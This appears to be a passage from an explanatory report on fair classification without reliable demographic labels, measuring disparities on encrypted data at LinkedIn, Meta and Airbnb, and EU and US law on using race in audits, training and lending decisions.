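The people a classifier serves worst may not belong to the group a developer is worried about. In the lending example, 200 of the group-blind rule's 270 mistakes involve applicants in A. The easiest pattern to find is that the rule refuses 180 low-signal applicants who would repay, 120 of them in A. If training gives these repayers slightly less than twice their normal weight, the best group-blind rule switches to approving everyone, and the error rate rises to 41 percent. B's 60 refused repayers then get loans, but so do 320 applicants who would not repay.

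Hashimoto and colleagues consider their own method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions for a similar reason. The minorities it protects may differ from the groups known to have suffered discrimination. Kenfack and colleagues' comparison supports this. The method by Lahoti and colleagues left a parity gap of 17.3 points on the income data, compared with 17.1 for ordinary training, and 29.0 points on COMPAS, compared with 28.5. Neither method aims for demographic parity, so these gaps don't mean the methods failed, but a developer who needs parity should not expect it from them.

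*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023), a broader benchmark, reported more favorable results. It compared 14 classifiers on four datasets after flipping people's recorded sex with probabilities from 10 to 90 percent. Four performed consistently well: a simple reweighting of the training data, the reductions method, Mozannar and colleagues' method for noisy reports, and Lahoti and colleagues' method without group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues' method was inaccurate on two datasets. Two other methods designed for noisy attributes were inaccurate on all four, so a method designed for noise isn't necessarily the best choice for noisy data.

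The benchmark is weaker evidence for training without group labels than it appears. Even without added noise, Lahoti and colleagues' method was unstable on one dataset and did not equalize the odds on another. It did well on the remaining two, but ordinary classifiers were also close to equal odds there. The reductions method came close to equal odds even when half of all sex labels were flipped, which leaves the labels with no information. Leaving sex out of the prediction was probably enough to achieve this on these datasets.

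The fairness measure could also hide disparities, because it averages the difference in true-positive rates and the difference in false-positive rates, and the two can cancel out. For example, a classifier gets a perfect score if, compared with men, its approval rate is 10 percentage points lower for qualified women and 10 points higher for unqualified women.

Recent methods use other clues to find the disadvantaged groups. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs of faces labeled with traits such as nose size. To predict one trait, the method first finds the other traits across which the model's accuracy varies most, then trains the model to separate every combination of those traits with the predicted one. On two collections of photographs, this significantly reduced differences by sex and age. The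 method can help only if some labeled trait correlates with the demographic attribute, which is likely for faces but less certain for a bank with a few financial features. *Grad2Fair* (2026) searches network data for similar clues, using training gradients instead of predicted demographics.

Majumdar and colleagues could report that result only because their test photographs were labeled with sex and age. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that testing their own method also requires such labels. Ghosh and colleagues add that a classifier that passes its tests can become unfair after launch if the population it classifies changes, so the developer continues to need some reliable demographic data.

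## Measuring disparities on encrypted demographic data

A company needs reliable demographic data to check a classifier for bias, but nobody at the company has to be able to read it. Certain kinds of encryption let two parties calculate a disparity between groups without either seeing which group any person belongs to. LinkedIn measures racial disparities this way, while Meta and Airbnb use other methods to protect privacy in similar measurements.

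### Adding up hidden numbers

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their secret data while learning nothing except the result. Andrew Yao introduced the problem in 1982 with the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. One common technique, additive secret sharing, splits each secret number into two parts that look random.

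Suppose a bank and a regulator want to know how many of three applicants are in group B. Each applicant's secret is 1 if they are in B and 0 if they are not. Each applicant picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends it to the regulator. Each applicant then subtracts that number from their secret, adds 100 if the result is negative, and sends the result to the bank.

| Applicant | Secret | Bank's share | Regulator's share |
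|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64 | 37 |
| 2 | 0 | 18 | 82 |
| 3 | 1 | 96 | 5 |
| Total (last two digits) | 2 | 78 | 24 |

The bank and the regulator each add up their own column and keep the last two digits. They then add the two totals, which gives 102. The last two digits are 02, so two applicants are in B. A single share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99 whatever the applicant's group, so neither the bank nor the regulator learns anything about an individual from its own shares. Real systems do the same with much larger numbers. The parties can also multiply or compare hidden numbers, but this takes more messages between them and is much slower.

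Additive homomorphic encryption is another way to add hidden numbers. Anyone can add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by a known one, but only the holder of the key can read the result:

$$\text{Enc}(m_1)\oplus\text{Enc}(m_2)=\text{Enc}(m_1+m_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad c\odot\text{Enc}(m)=\text{Enc}(c\,m)$$

The Paillier cipher, which LinkedIn uses, hides each number in an exponent and mixes in randomness. Multiplying two encrypted numbers therefore adds the hidden numbers, just as $2^3\times 2^4=2^7$.

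### Training and certifying a fair model

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) proposed using secret sharing to train and check fair models. Applicants split their demographic attribute between a company and a regulator, as in the example above. Giving the attribute to a trusted third party would be simpler, but applicants would have to trust that party's security, and the company would have to show it the model.

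The proposal covers three tasks. The company and the regulator can train a fair model together, or check and certify an existing one. The regulator keeps a digital fingerprint of the certified model and, if a customer later challenges a decision, can use it to check whether that model would have made the same one. Neither the company nor the regulator ever sees the attribute, and the regulator doesn't see the model either.

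Kilbertus and colleagues timed the calculations on a laptop. Training consisted of ten passes through the data.

| Dataset | Training records | Certification | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 512 | 0.25 seconds | 1 minute |
| COMPAS | 4,096 | 0.29 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Adult income | 16,384 | 0.80 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Bank marketing | 32,768 | 0.83 seconds | 51 minutes |
| Police stops | 65,536 | 0.77 seconds | 111 minutes |

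These times exclude some preparation that the parties must do once in advance. Training was still several orders of magnitude slower than without encryption, even though the models were simple logistic regressions. Because division is so slow on hidden numbers, Kilbertus and colleagues used batch sizes that were powers of two, which let them shift binary digits instead of dividing. They also replaced the curve in logistic regression with straight lines. Accuracy stayed within 4 percent of a standard method's accuracy without encryption. But on COMPAS, where they required fairness for seven attributes at once, the classifier tended to predict the negative outcome for everyone when the fairness limits were strict.

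The certificate is weaker than it sounds because it limits a correlation between the attribute and the model's score instead of the gap in approval rates. This is the approximation by Zafar and colleagues that failed on credit data in the comparison by Lipton and colleagues. Dividing all of a model's weights by 100 shrinks its scores, which helps it pass without changing any decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues found that one of their three training techniques met the requirement merely by shrinking the weights.

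The privacy guarantee also assumes that the company and the regulator follow the procedure and don't pool their shares. Applicants will answer only if they believe this. Jahangirirad, Kyi and Biega (2026) note that little is known about how the design of such procedures affects people's willingness to take part. They surveyed 833 people in Europe to find out.

### How LinkedIn measures racial disparities

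Only about 6 percent of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race, in a voluntary survey. LinkedIn tried to correct statistically for differences between members who answered and those who didn't. The corrected estimates showed the right direction of disparities, but their size wasn't reliable. In June 2026, Osoba and colleagues described the system LinkedIn uses instead.

The system involves two teams. A fairness team holds the demographic estimates, and a product team holds the scores and outcomes of the ranking system under test. A measurement has five steps:

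1. The fairness team applies randomized response to the survey answers, which makes about 5 percent of them false. It estimates race probabilities for other members from their surnames and ZIP codes. It also lowers any probability above 82.5 percent by a small random amount, so that survey answers don't stand out as nearly certain.
2. The teams match their records. The fairness team encrypts its member IDs and race probabilities, deletes the readable table, and sends the encrypted one to the product team. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and returns them. It also sends its own table, with encrypted IDs and test values, and the fairness team encrypts those IDs a second time. The order of encryption makes no difference, just as $(2^3)^5=(2^5)^3$, so each member now has the same doubly encrypted ID in both tables. The fairness team joins the tables and deletes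 the IDs.
3. The fairness team decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached. It multiplies each encrypted test value by the member's probability of belonging to a group, and adds up the results without being able to read them.
4. The product team decrypts the totals and calculates an average for each group.
5. Both teams destroy their keys, which they kept only in working memory, and delete all data about individual members.

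For group $j$, the average is

$$\mu_j=\frac{\sum_i p_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i p_{ij}}$$

where $v_i$ is member $i$'s test value and $p_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that the member belongs to the group. Suppose a test value of 1 means that the system wrongly flagged someone. Three members have values of 1, 0 and 1, and their probabilities of belonging to group B are 70, 20 and 50 percent. The cipher works only with whole numbers, so the fairness team multiplies the probabilities by 10. The totals are 7 + 5 = 12 and 7 + 2 + 5 = 14, which gives a rate of 86 percent for the group.

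The product team is supposed to learn the rate but not the two totals, so the fairness team multiplies both totals by the same secret random number. If that number is 9, the product team decrypts 108 and 126. This hides less than intended, because the product team can divide both numbers by their largest common factor, 18, to get 6 and 7. If the original totals had no common factor, the same calculation would recover them exactly and reveal roughly how many people in the data belong to the group, though not who they are.

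### What LinkedIn found and how far to trust it

Osoba and colleagues tested the encrypted calculation on 40,000 artificial searches with known answers. The results were correct to within 0.0003, which shows that the encrypted arithmetic works. But the researchers had generated race probabilities unrelated to outcomes, so the right answer was the same for every pair of groups. The test therefore could not have revealed a mistake that mixed up the groups. It also did not measure errors in the race estimates.

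LinkedIn has reported measurements of two ranking systems, the first of which ranks members. Osoba and colleagues looked within its top six ranks for neighboring pairs in which the lower-ranked member had the better outcome, which would suggest unfair treatment if it happened consistently to one group. They compared black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no statistically significant sign of such a pattern. They pooled the three groups because the test needs many neighboring pairs from each combination of groups.

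For the other system, which recommends items, they compared the quality of recommendations across six racial groups and again found no significant difference. But quality in all six groups was below 80 percent of the figure for the full test data, probably because the measurement excludes people outside the United States, for whom the surname method doesn't work, and residents of some US states with stricter privacy laws. The comparison between groups may still be fair, but it covers only some of the system's users.

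The test for a disparity is also fairly lenient. The teams resample the encrypted records 1,000 times to find a confidence interval for each group, and report a disparity only if some intervals don't overlap. Two 95 percent intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The intervals don't include the uncertainty in the race estimates. A member whose surname and ZIP code suggest no particular group counts almost equally toward all of them, which makes real gaps look smaller.

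Osoba and colleagues don't report the running time or computing cost. The 1,000 resamples require 1,000 times as many encrypted additions, but these can be split among many computers. Testing was the largest development cost. It cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable program run by one team, because many errors appeared only when the two teams' programs interacted.

The encryption mainly protects members from a curious employee or a thief who gets into one team's files. It can't protect them from LinkedIn itself, which employs both teams and could estimate anyone's race from a surname and a ZIP code. A dishonest product team might also get around the encryption by submitting a test value of 1 for one member and 0 for everyone else, then using the resulting averages to estimate that member's race probabilities. The fairness team wouldn't notice, because it can't read the test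 values. LinkedIn requires legal approval, prohibits some measurements and sets a minimum number of people per measurement, but a minimum wouldn't stop this trick.

For members who answered the survey, the remaining protection would be the noise in their answers. With a privacy budget of 4.5, a noisy answer can be up to 90 times as likely under one true answer as under another, which is weak protection by itself. LinkedIn doesn't store the noisy answers, so each measurement presumably uses fresh noise. If so, the budgets add up, reaching 45 after ten measurements.

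### Meta and Airbnb

Meta's Variance Reduction System measures disparities and acts on them by changing who sees housing ads. Meta developed it with the US Department of Justice (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*) and planned to extend it to job and credit ads. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system compares the people who saw each ad with the people the advertiser wanted to reach. If women make up 50 percent of the intended audience but 35 percent of the views, the gap is 15 percentage points.

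Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes in batches and adds noise to the counts for each group. If an ad has reached too few women, a controller can raise its bid in the automatic auction for a place on a user's screen. In a two-week trial that counted only ads with at least 300 views, the share of housing ads with a gap of more than 10 points fell by 76 percent for gender and 54 percent for race when the controller could both raise and lower bids.

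The controller receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and the direction of the ad's current gaps, but not the user's gender or race. Its training rewards it for raising bids when the user belongs to a group the ad has missed, so in effect it learns to infer the group from the activity. The best group-blind lending rule works the same way. The noise keeps individual records out of the feedback, but it doesn't stop the controller from learning the general pattern between activity and group.

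An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks the system's results for the Justice Department, but the calculation it checks uses a 50 percent cutoff for estimated race. Chen and colleagues found that a cutoff like this exaggerated racial gaps in mortgage approvals, so the official figures could be inaccurate too. Meta does use secure multiparty computation elsewhere. Its *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* describes a voluntary survey of Instagram users' race, and Silicon Republic reported that the survey company would split the answers among outside organizations.

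Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which began in 2020, measures whether hosts turn away guests because of their apparent race. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, explain that an outside partner labels each guest's perceived race from a first name and a profile photo. Surname estimates were not accurate enough for this purpose, and hosts react to the race they perceive, which may differ from the race a guest would report.

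Before Airbnb receives the labels, it makes the booking records k-anonymous, meaning that at least $k$ guests share each combination of values. For example, one guest with one acceptance and one rejection and another with one acceptance and two rejections both get a record of 1 acceptance and 1.5 rejections. Airbnb drops guests who don't fit any group. It encrypts the names and photos so that only the partner can decrypt them, which keeps Airbnb from later using them to link the labels to accounts. If everyone in a group of matching records has the same perceived race, Airbnb changes one label at random. It deletes the data after 30 days.

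Anonymizing the records in groups of 5 or 10 guests raised the smallest change an experiment could reliably detect by at most 20 percent. But someone who knows a guest's booking history can still guess that guest's label with 80 percent confidence if four of the five guests with matching records have the same label. Basu and colleagues chose not to use differential privacy because they wanted to prevent anyone from learning guests' races with certainty on a large scale, not to prevent good guesses. Airbnb has since extended the method to other measurements. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts first check that the anonymized records still resemble the originals closely enough.

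| System | Who holds the demographic data | Noise or anonymity | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | One internal team, while another holds the scores | Encryption, and noise in survey answers | Group averages |
| Meta's housing ads | An internal tool that works in batches | Noise in group counts | Estimated gaps for each ad, which change who sees it |
| Airbnb | An outside partner, then Airbnb without names | Matching records and some changed labels | Booking rates by perceived race |

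Of the three, only Airbnb has published a disparity that it tracked over time. Its *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that 91.4 percent of booking attempts by guests perceived as black succeeded in 2021, compared with 94.1 percent for guests perceived as white. By 2023 the rates were 94.8 and 96.2 percent, so the gap had fallen from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Airbnb attributes part of this drop to changes such as letting more guests book without a host's approval, but a comparison of two years can't show how much they contributed.

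### What the result still reveals

Jagielski and colleagues argue that secure multiparty computation is the wrong guarantee for someone who wants to keep their race private. The computation ensures that the parties learn only the result, but the result may reveal a great deal. Suppose a fourth person joins the three applicants in the first example, and the bank and the regulator repeat their calculation. If the total rises from two to three, both learn, without breaking the encryption, that the new applicant is in B.

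A finished model can reveal even more. The support vector machine mentioned earlier stores some of its training records because it scores a new applicant $x$ by comparing them with those people:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)$$

Here $x_i$ is the record of a past applicant, $y_i$ is that person's outcome, $K$ measures how similar two records are, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. Most weights are zero, and the model stores only the records with nonzero weights, which are mainly those of borderline cases and people the model misclassifies. When race is a feature, the bank can read it in those records even if training was perfectly encrypted. This is true even if race is unrelated to everything else in the data, so that the bank could not have guessed it.

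The example doesn't apply directly to the models of Kilbertus and colleagues, which don't use race as an input and store only one weight per feature. Jagielski and colleagues reply that leaks can occur without race as an input, and that researchers have recovered training records from neural networks. The set-up in *Blind Justice* also has its own weakness, because the company knows every applicant's other features and knows that the model is fair. In the study by Ferry and colleagues, an observer in the same position used the fairness guarantee to improve guesses about people's attributes.

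Encryption protects the records from the people doing the calculation, and differential privacy limits what anyone who sees the result can learn from one person's record. A bank can use both by adding random noise to the result before anyone decrypts it. Jagielski and colleagues suggest running their private training methods this way. Neither technique protects an applicant whose ZIP code already reveals their race.

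Tools for computing on encrypted data are well suited to measuring disparities, because the measurement needs little more than sums, which are the easiest calculation to do on encrypted numbers. LinkedIn's product team does the sorting and comparing on its own data before encrypting anything. The teams can run the calculation overnight, and small random errors in individual records largely average out over thousands of people.

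A bank that wanted to use encrypted group membership in every loan decision would have none of these advantages. It would have to compare a hidden number with a threshold for each applicant, the regulator's computers would have to be available each time, and any noise could change the decision. Jagielski and colleagues thought in 2019 that this was probably not feasible. Faster computers and better methods may change that, but the decision could still reveal the applicant's group, as an approval does for low-signal applicants in the lending example.

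## What the law allows developers to collect and use

Encryption can stop a company's staff from reading demographic data, but the company still needs legal permission to hold it. EU privacy law bans the processing of data on race, religion or health unless an exception applies. The United States has no such general ban, but its credit law limits what lenders may ask, and its discrimination laws forbid most decisions that depend on race or sex. In both places, developers usually have more freedom to measure a racial disparity than to use someone's race in a decision about them.

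| Use of a person's race | European Union | United States, credit |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Banned, with exceptions | Banned for most consumer loans, required for home loans |
| Audit | Allowed under strict conditions | Allowed |
| Training | Probably allowed to correct bias | Uncertain |
| Prediction | Probably banned in most cases | Banned, with narrow exceptions |

### Collection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits collecting, storing or analyzing "special category data" unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This category includes data about racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identifies a person. A record of someone's disability usually counts as health data.

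Sex and age are not special categories of data. A bank still needs an ordinary legal ground to use them and may not collect more than it needs, but it can compare its error rates for men and women without relying on an exception. It does need an exception to compare error rates across ethnic groups, and it probably can't avoid the ban by estimating ethnicity from surnames. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the same protection covers data that indirectly reveals a special category, such as a spouse's name that reveals someone's sexual orientation.

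Consent is a weak basis for an audit, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. LinkedIn had this problem with its voluntary survey in the United States, even after correcting for who answered.

In the United States, lenders must follow Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, but not age. A lender may ask the forbidden questions for a "self-test" of its own compliance, but it must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that it is not allowed to hold their answer or refusal against them.

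For home loans, by contrast, lenders must ask applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor lending. Certain lenders to small businesses will have a similar duty from January 1, 2028, the compliance date the CFPB set this year. The CFPB also reduced what these lenders must report. According to its *12 CFR Part 1002*, they no longer have to give prices or reasons for refusals, and they report race only in broad categories.

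An applicant's race is just as sensitive on a mortgage form as on a car loan form, but the rules for the two kinds of loan have had very different results. Chen and colleagues could check race estimates against what millions of mortgage applicants had reported. Auditors of car loans have had to estimate race from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors.

### Audits in the EU

Since July 27, 2026, the EU has had a broad exception for bias testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It lets organizations process special category data "exceptionally", and only as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

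1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it with state-of-the-art security and privacy methods, including pseudonyms.
3. Only authorized people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organization controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
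5. The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act already gave a permission with the same conditions, but only to providers, the organizations that develop a system, and only for high-risk systems. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. The new regulation deleted Article 10(5) and moved its contents to Article 4a. It also extended the permission to deployers, the organizations that use a system, and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. In these added cases, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. One example in the regulation is a tool that scores applications for public permits.

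A bank that buys a credit model can therefore use its own applicants' ethnicity to test the model for bias, which Article 10(5) did not allow. But the extended permission expressly creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, although the same regulation postponed that duty to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the AI Act allows credit-model providers to test for ethnic bias but doesn't require it.

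The European Commission had proposed a looser version. According to a Council of the European Union summary, it would have let providers and deployers of all AI systems process this data "with the appropriate safeguards". The processing had to be necessary, rather than strictly necessary as under Article 10(5). In a joint opinion on January 20, 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted a wider permission in principle, but asked lawmakers to keep the stricter test and to limit the extension to biases with serious enough effects. The final text largely follows this advice. Digital-rights groups such as European Digital Rights had opposed the Commission's broader package of changes to digital law as a rollback of existing protections.

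Disabilities vary so much that a hiring program may work poorly for people with one kind and not another, and developers would need detailed health data to detect this. But that detail also makes each person easier to identify, and someone could lose a job if their record leaked.

The fourth condition could make audits of small groups harder. Suppose ten small lenders each have records of 50 minority borrowers who repaid. If one lender measures a true-positive rate of 70 percent on its 50 records, the estimate has a typical sampling error of 6.5 percentage points. With all 500 records, the error would be about 2 points. Article 4a doesn't allow the lenders to pool their records, though they could probably share totals that are truly anonymous.

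The condition also affects which of the privacy methods described earlier a company can use. LinkedIn's design seems to meet it, because both teams are inside one company. Airbnb's design depends on an outside partner that sees names and photos, so a European version would need a different legal basis or an argument that the partner is acting on Airbnb's behalf. It is less clear how the condition applies to secret sharing with a regulator, where the other party receives only numbers that look random.

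A bank that has deleted its records has to ask people again before it can check whether its classifier is still fair. Deletion also doesn't remove what the model has learned from the records, so membership inference may still work. US rules on self-tests instead require lenders to keep all written information about the test for 25 months after completing it.

The UK kept the GDPR's ban when it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 has a simpler exception for audits. The exception lets an organization process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to check whether it treats groups equally. The organization may not use the exception to make decisions about particular people, and anyone can tell it in writing to stop processing their data.

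### What happens when agencies lack the data

For about 50 years, laws have limited how much personal data US federal agencies collect and share. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (King, Ho and colleagues, 2023) examines how these limits affected agencies when a 2021 executive order directed them to assess their programs for racial disparities. It covers agencies that handle large numbers of claims and every agency that published an equity plan.

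Few people objected to the assessments on privacy grounds, and many agencies planned substantial work. But major agencies did not collect data on race, and the Privacy Act of 1974 could forbid them to link their records to another agency's. The Paperwork Reduction Act made it hard to add new questions. Until 2022, the Department of Agriculture filled in people's race by "visual observation" when they had not given it. King and colleagues concluded that the legal, technical and bureaucratic hurdles were severe even for agencies that wanted the data.

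The study documents obstacles, so it can't show how many disparities went unnoticed. The limits on sharing can help prevent abuses like the army's use of census counts against Japanese Americans in 1942. But when an agency guesses people's race by looking at them, its data are less accurate and those people gain little privacy. President Trump revoked the 2021 order in January 2025, so it no longer requires agencies to make these assessments.

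### Disparate impact, the main legal reason to audit

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, for example by relaxing credit standards for white applicants but not for similar black applicants. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking policy that harms one group more than others without a sufficient reason. The Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer required high school diplomas and test scores that kept out many more black workers and had little to do with the jobs. The employer can usually defend such a policy by showing a business need, but the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need.

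A lender whose classifier never receives an applicant's race is unlikely to be liable for disparate treatment. If the classifier rejects far more black applicants than white ones, the lender's legal risk comes mainly from disparate impact. Without that risk, lenders have much less reason to measure the gap.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organizations that receive its funding. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the main laws on employment, age discrimination at work and housing. Workers, tenants and mortgage applicants can therefore still sue, even if federal agencies won't.

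The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. Regulation B had recognized them since 1977 under the name "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), issued on April 22 and effective July 21, removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognize it.

The bureau argues mainly from the laws' wording. The employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the housing law in effect forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable". The Supreme Court relied on such phrases, which refer to results. The credit law forbids only discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, a phrase the bureau reads as referring to motive. Opponents reply that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact, and that Congress chose those words soon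 afterward. They also cite guidance in a 1976 Senate report that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices and use *Griggs* as a guide.

The bureau also argued that the effects test defeats the purpose of the law, because lenders who want to avoid being sued may take race into account when they design their policies. Critics answered that the bureau gave no examples. The worry is reasonable, since training a model for fairness does take race into account. But critics also have a point that intentional discrimination is hard to prove in automated credit models, because a model can produce a large racial gap without anyone intending it.

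Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and two groups of plaintiffs have sued. The plaintiffs in the first suit, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), include SolasAI, which sells software for finding and reducing bias in models. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to block the rule while the case continues, and the parties will file written arguments until January 12, 2027. The case will probably reach the Supreme Court, according to the blog, and the Court may well side with the bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29, 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

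As of December 2026, the new rule is in force. A rejected applicant can still argue in court that the Act itself forbids discriminatory effects, but lenders who follow the bureau's official interpretation in good faith have a defense. State laws may also allow disparate-impact claims, and mortgage lenders remain subject to the housing law. Several lenders' groups told the bureau that lenders would therefore still need to check the effects of their policies, and asked it to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to do so.

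The change therefore matters most for credit cards and car loans. These lenders may not ask about race except in a self-test, and federal regulators no longer hold them responsible for unintended disparities. The Ally Bank settlement came from a case about the effects of the bank's car-loan pricing, and under the current rule the bureau could not bring such a case on effects alone.

EU law has both concepts and calls them direct and indirect discrimination. A European lender whose neutral policy puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage must show that the policy is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The lender therefore has a legal reason to look for disparities even where Article 4a imposes no duty.

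### Training

Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, and methods that use the attribute only in training seem to fit it well. With the reductions method, for example, the developer can delete the attribute once training ends. Before using the attribute, the developer would have to show that synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough.

US lenders face more uncertainty because the new rule also changed the official interpretation of what counts as discrimination. The amended text, in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, allows neutral criteria unless a lender designs or uses them as proxies for race or another protected characteristic with the "intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. This wording covers attempts to help a group as well as to harm it.

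The lending example shows why that could be a problem. In the version with a credit union account, 40 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B have one. Only 38 percent of applicants with a low signal and an account would repay, so a bank interested only in repayment would refuse them. Under the most accurate group-blind rule with equal true-positive rates, the bank approves about 97 percent of them, because approving them raises B's true-positive rate more than A's. If A and B are racial groups, the bank has favored a feature because of its link to race. A court could plausibly see this as an intentional proxy, although the bank never uses anyone's race to make a decision. The bank might answer that it intended to treat creditworthy people equally, not to give anyone an advantage. No official guidance in the commentary settles which view is right.

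Choosing between finished models is probably legally safer than fair training. If two models are equally accurate and one has a smaller racial gap, a lender can pick that one without changing the weight of any feature. Mortgage lenders have a particular reason to do this because a plaintiff can win under the housing law by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. But searching through hundreds of models for the smallest gap uses race to choose the model, much as fair training does, so the legal difference between the two is small.

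Lenders may also lack data they can lawfully train on. Under the commentary, a lender may not consider race data from a self-test when evaluating creditworthiness. Using the data to set penalties during training differs slightly from considering an applicant's race, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise against it.

Randomized classifiers also make it harder for lenders to explain refusals. A lender that refuses someone has to state the principal reasons, and these must be factors that its scoring system used. With the random mixture from the reductions method, the lender would have to cite the factors in whichever classifier it drew, even though another applicant with the same features could get a loan. That makes the version that returns a single classifier more practical for credit.

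### Prediction

Age is the only protected characteristic that a US lender may use as a variable in a credit score. The scoring system must be statistically sound and treat applicants aged 62 or older at least as favorably as younger ones. In the lending example, if B consists of people aged 62 or older, the bank may use the most accurate group-aware rule, which approves everyone in B and has an error rate of 25 percent. If the older applicants are in A instead, that rule would be illegal because it would refuse older people with a low signal and approve younger ones with the same signal. The bank would then have to use the group-blind rule, which has an error rate of 27 percent.

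The commentary allows lenders to use a form of decoupled classifier, with one model for people in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. Because the second model covers a wide range of ages, the commentary doesn't treat the lender as scoring age.

Lenders used to have an exception for race and sex. They could set up a "special purpose credit program" for people who probably would not get credit on their usual terms, and could require participants to share a characteristic such as race. Since July 2026, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex as a condition of eligibility for these programs. The second lawsuit also challenges this change.

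US employment law has explicitly banned separate thresholds since 1991. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service converted aptitude test scores into percentiles within each applicant's racial group, so two people with the same number of right answers could get different scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it illegal to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or "use different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that applied the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues to a hiring test would be doing what the Act prohibits. The ban predates programs that rank résumés, and it is less certain that these programs count as tests.

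In the EU, Article 4a is more naturally read as allowing a bank to use ethnicity to find and repair a bias, but not as a permanent input to a classifier. A bank could argue that separate thresholds for each group correct a bias and can't work without each applicant's ethnicity. But the bank must delete the data once the bias is corrected, which implies that the correction will end. With group thresholds, the correction never ends, because the disparity returns as soon as the bank stops using the attribute. The bank could delete each applicant's answer after the decision, but it would still have to ask every new applicant, which is hard to reconcile with a permission for exceptional use. A court could read the article differently.

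Explicit consent would solve the privacy problem but not the discrimination problem. EU law forbids treating people less favorably because of their ethnic origin when providing services such as credit, with limited exceptions for measures that compensate for disadvantage. If a bank refuses a low-signal applicant from A whom it would have approved in B, that applicant has a strong complaint.

The law can forbid using an attribute even when it improves predictions. European insurers used to charge men and women different premiums, which EU law allowed where sex was an important factor in the risk. The Court of Justice struck down this exemption in 2011, and since December 21, 2012 insurers have been barred from basing new customers' premiums on their sex. Privacy law had not prevented the practice, because sex is not special category data.

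European hospitals can use sensitive data more freely because the GDPR has a separate exception for diagnosis and treatment. A doctor who needs a patient's ethnicity for a risk estimate doesn't depend on Article 4a and can keep the information in the patient's record.
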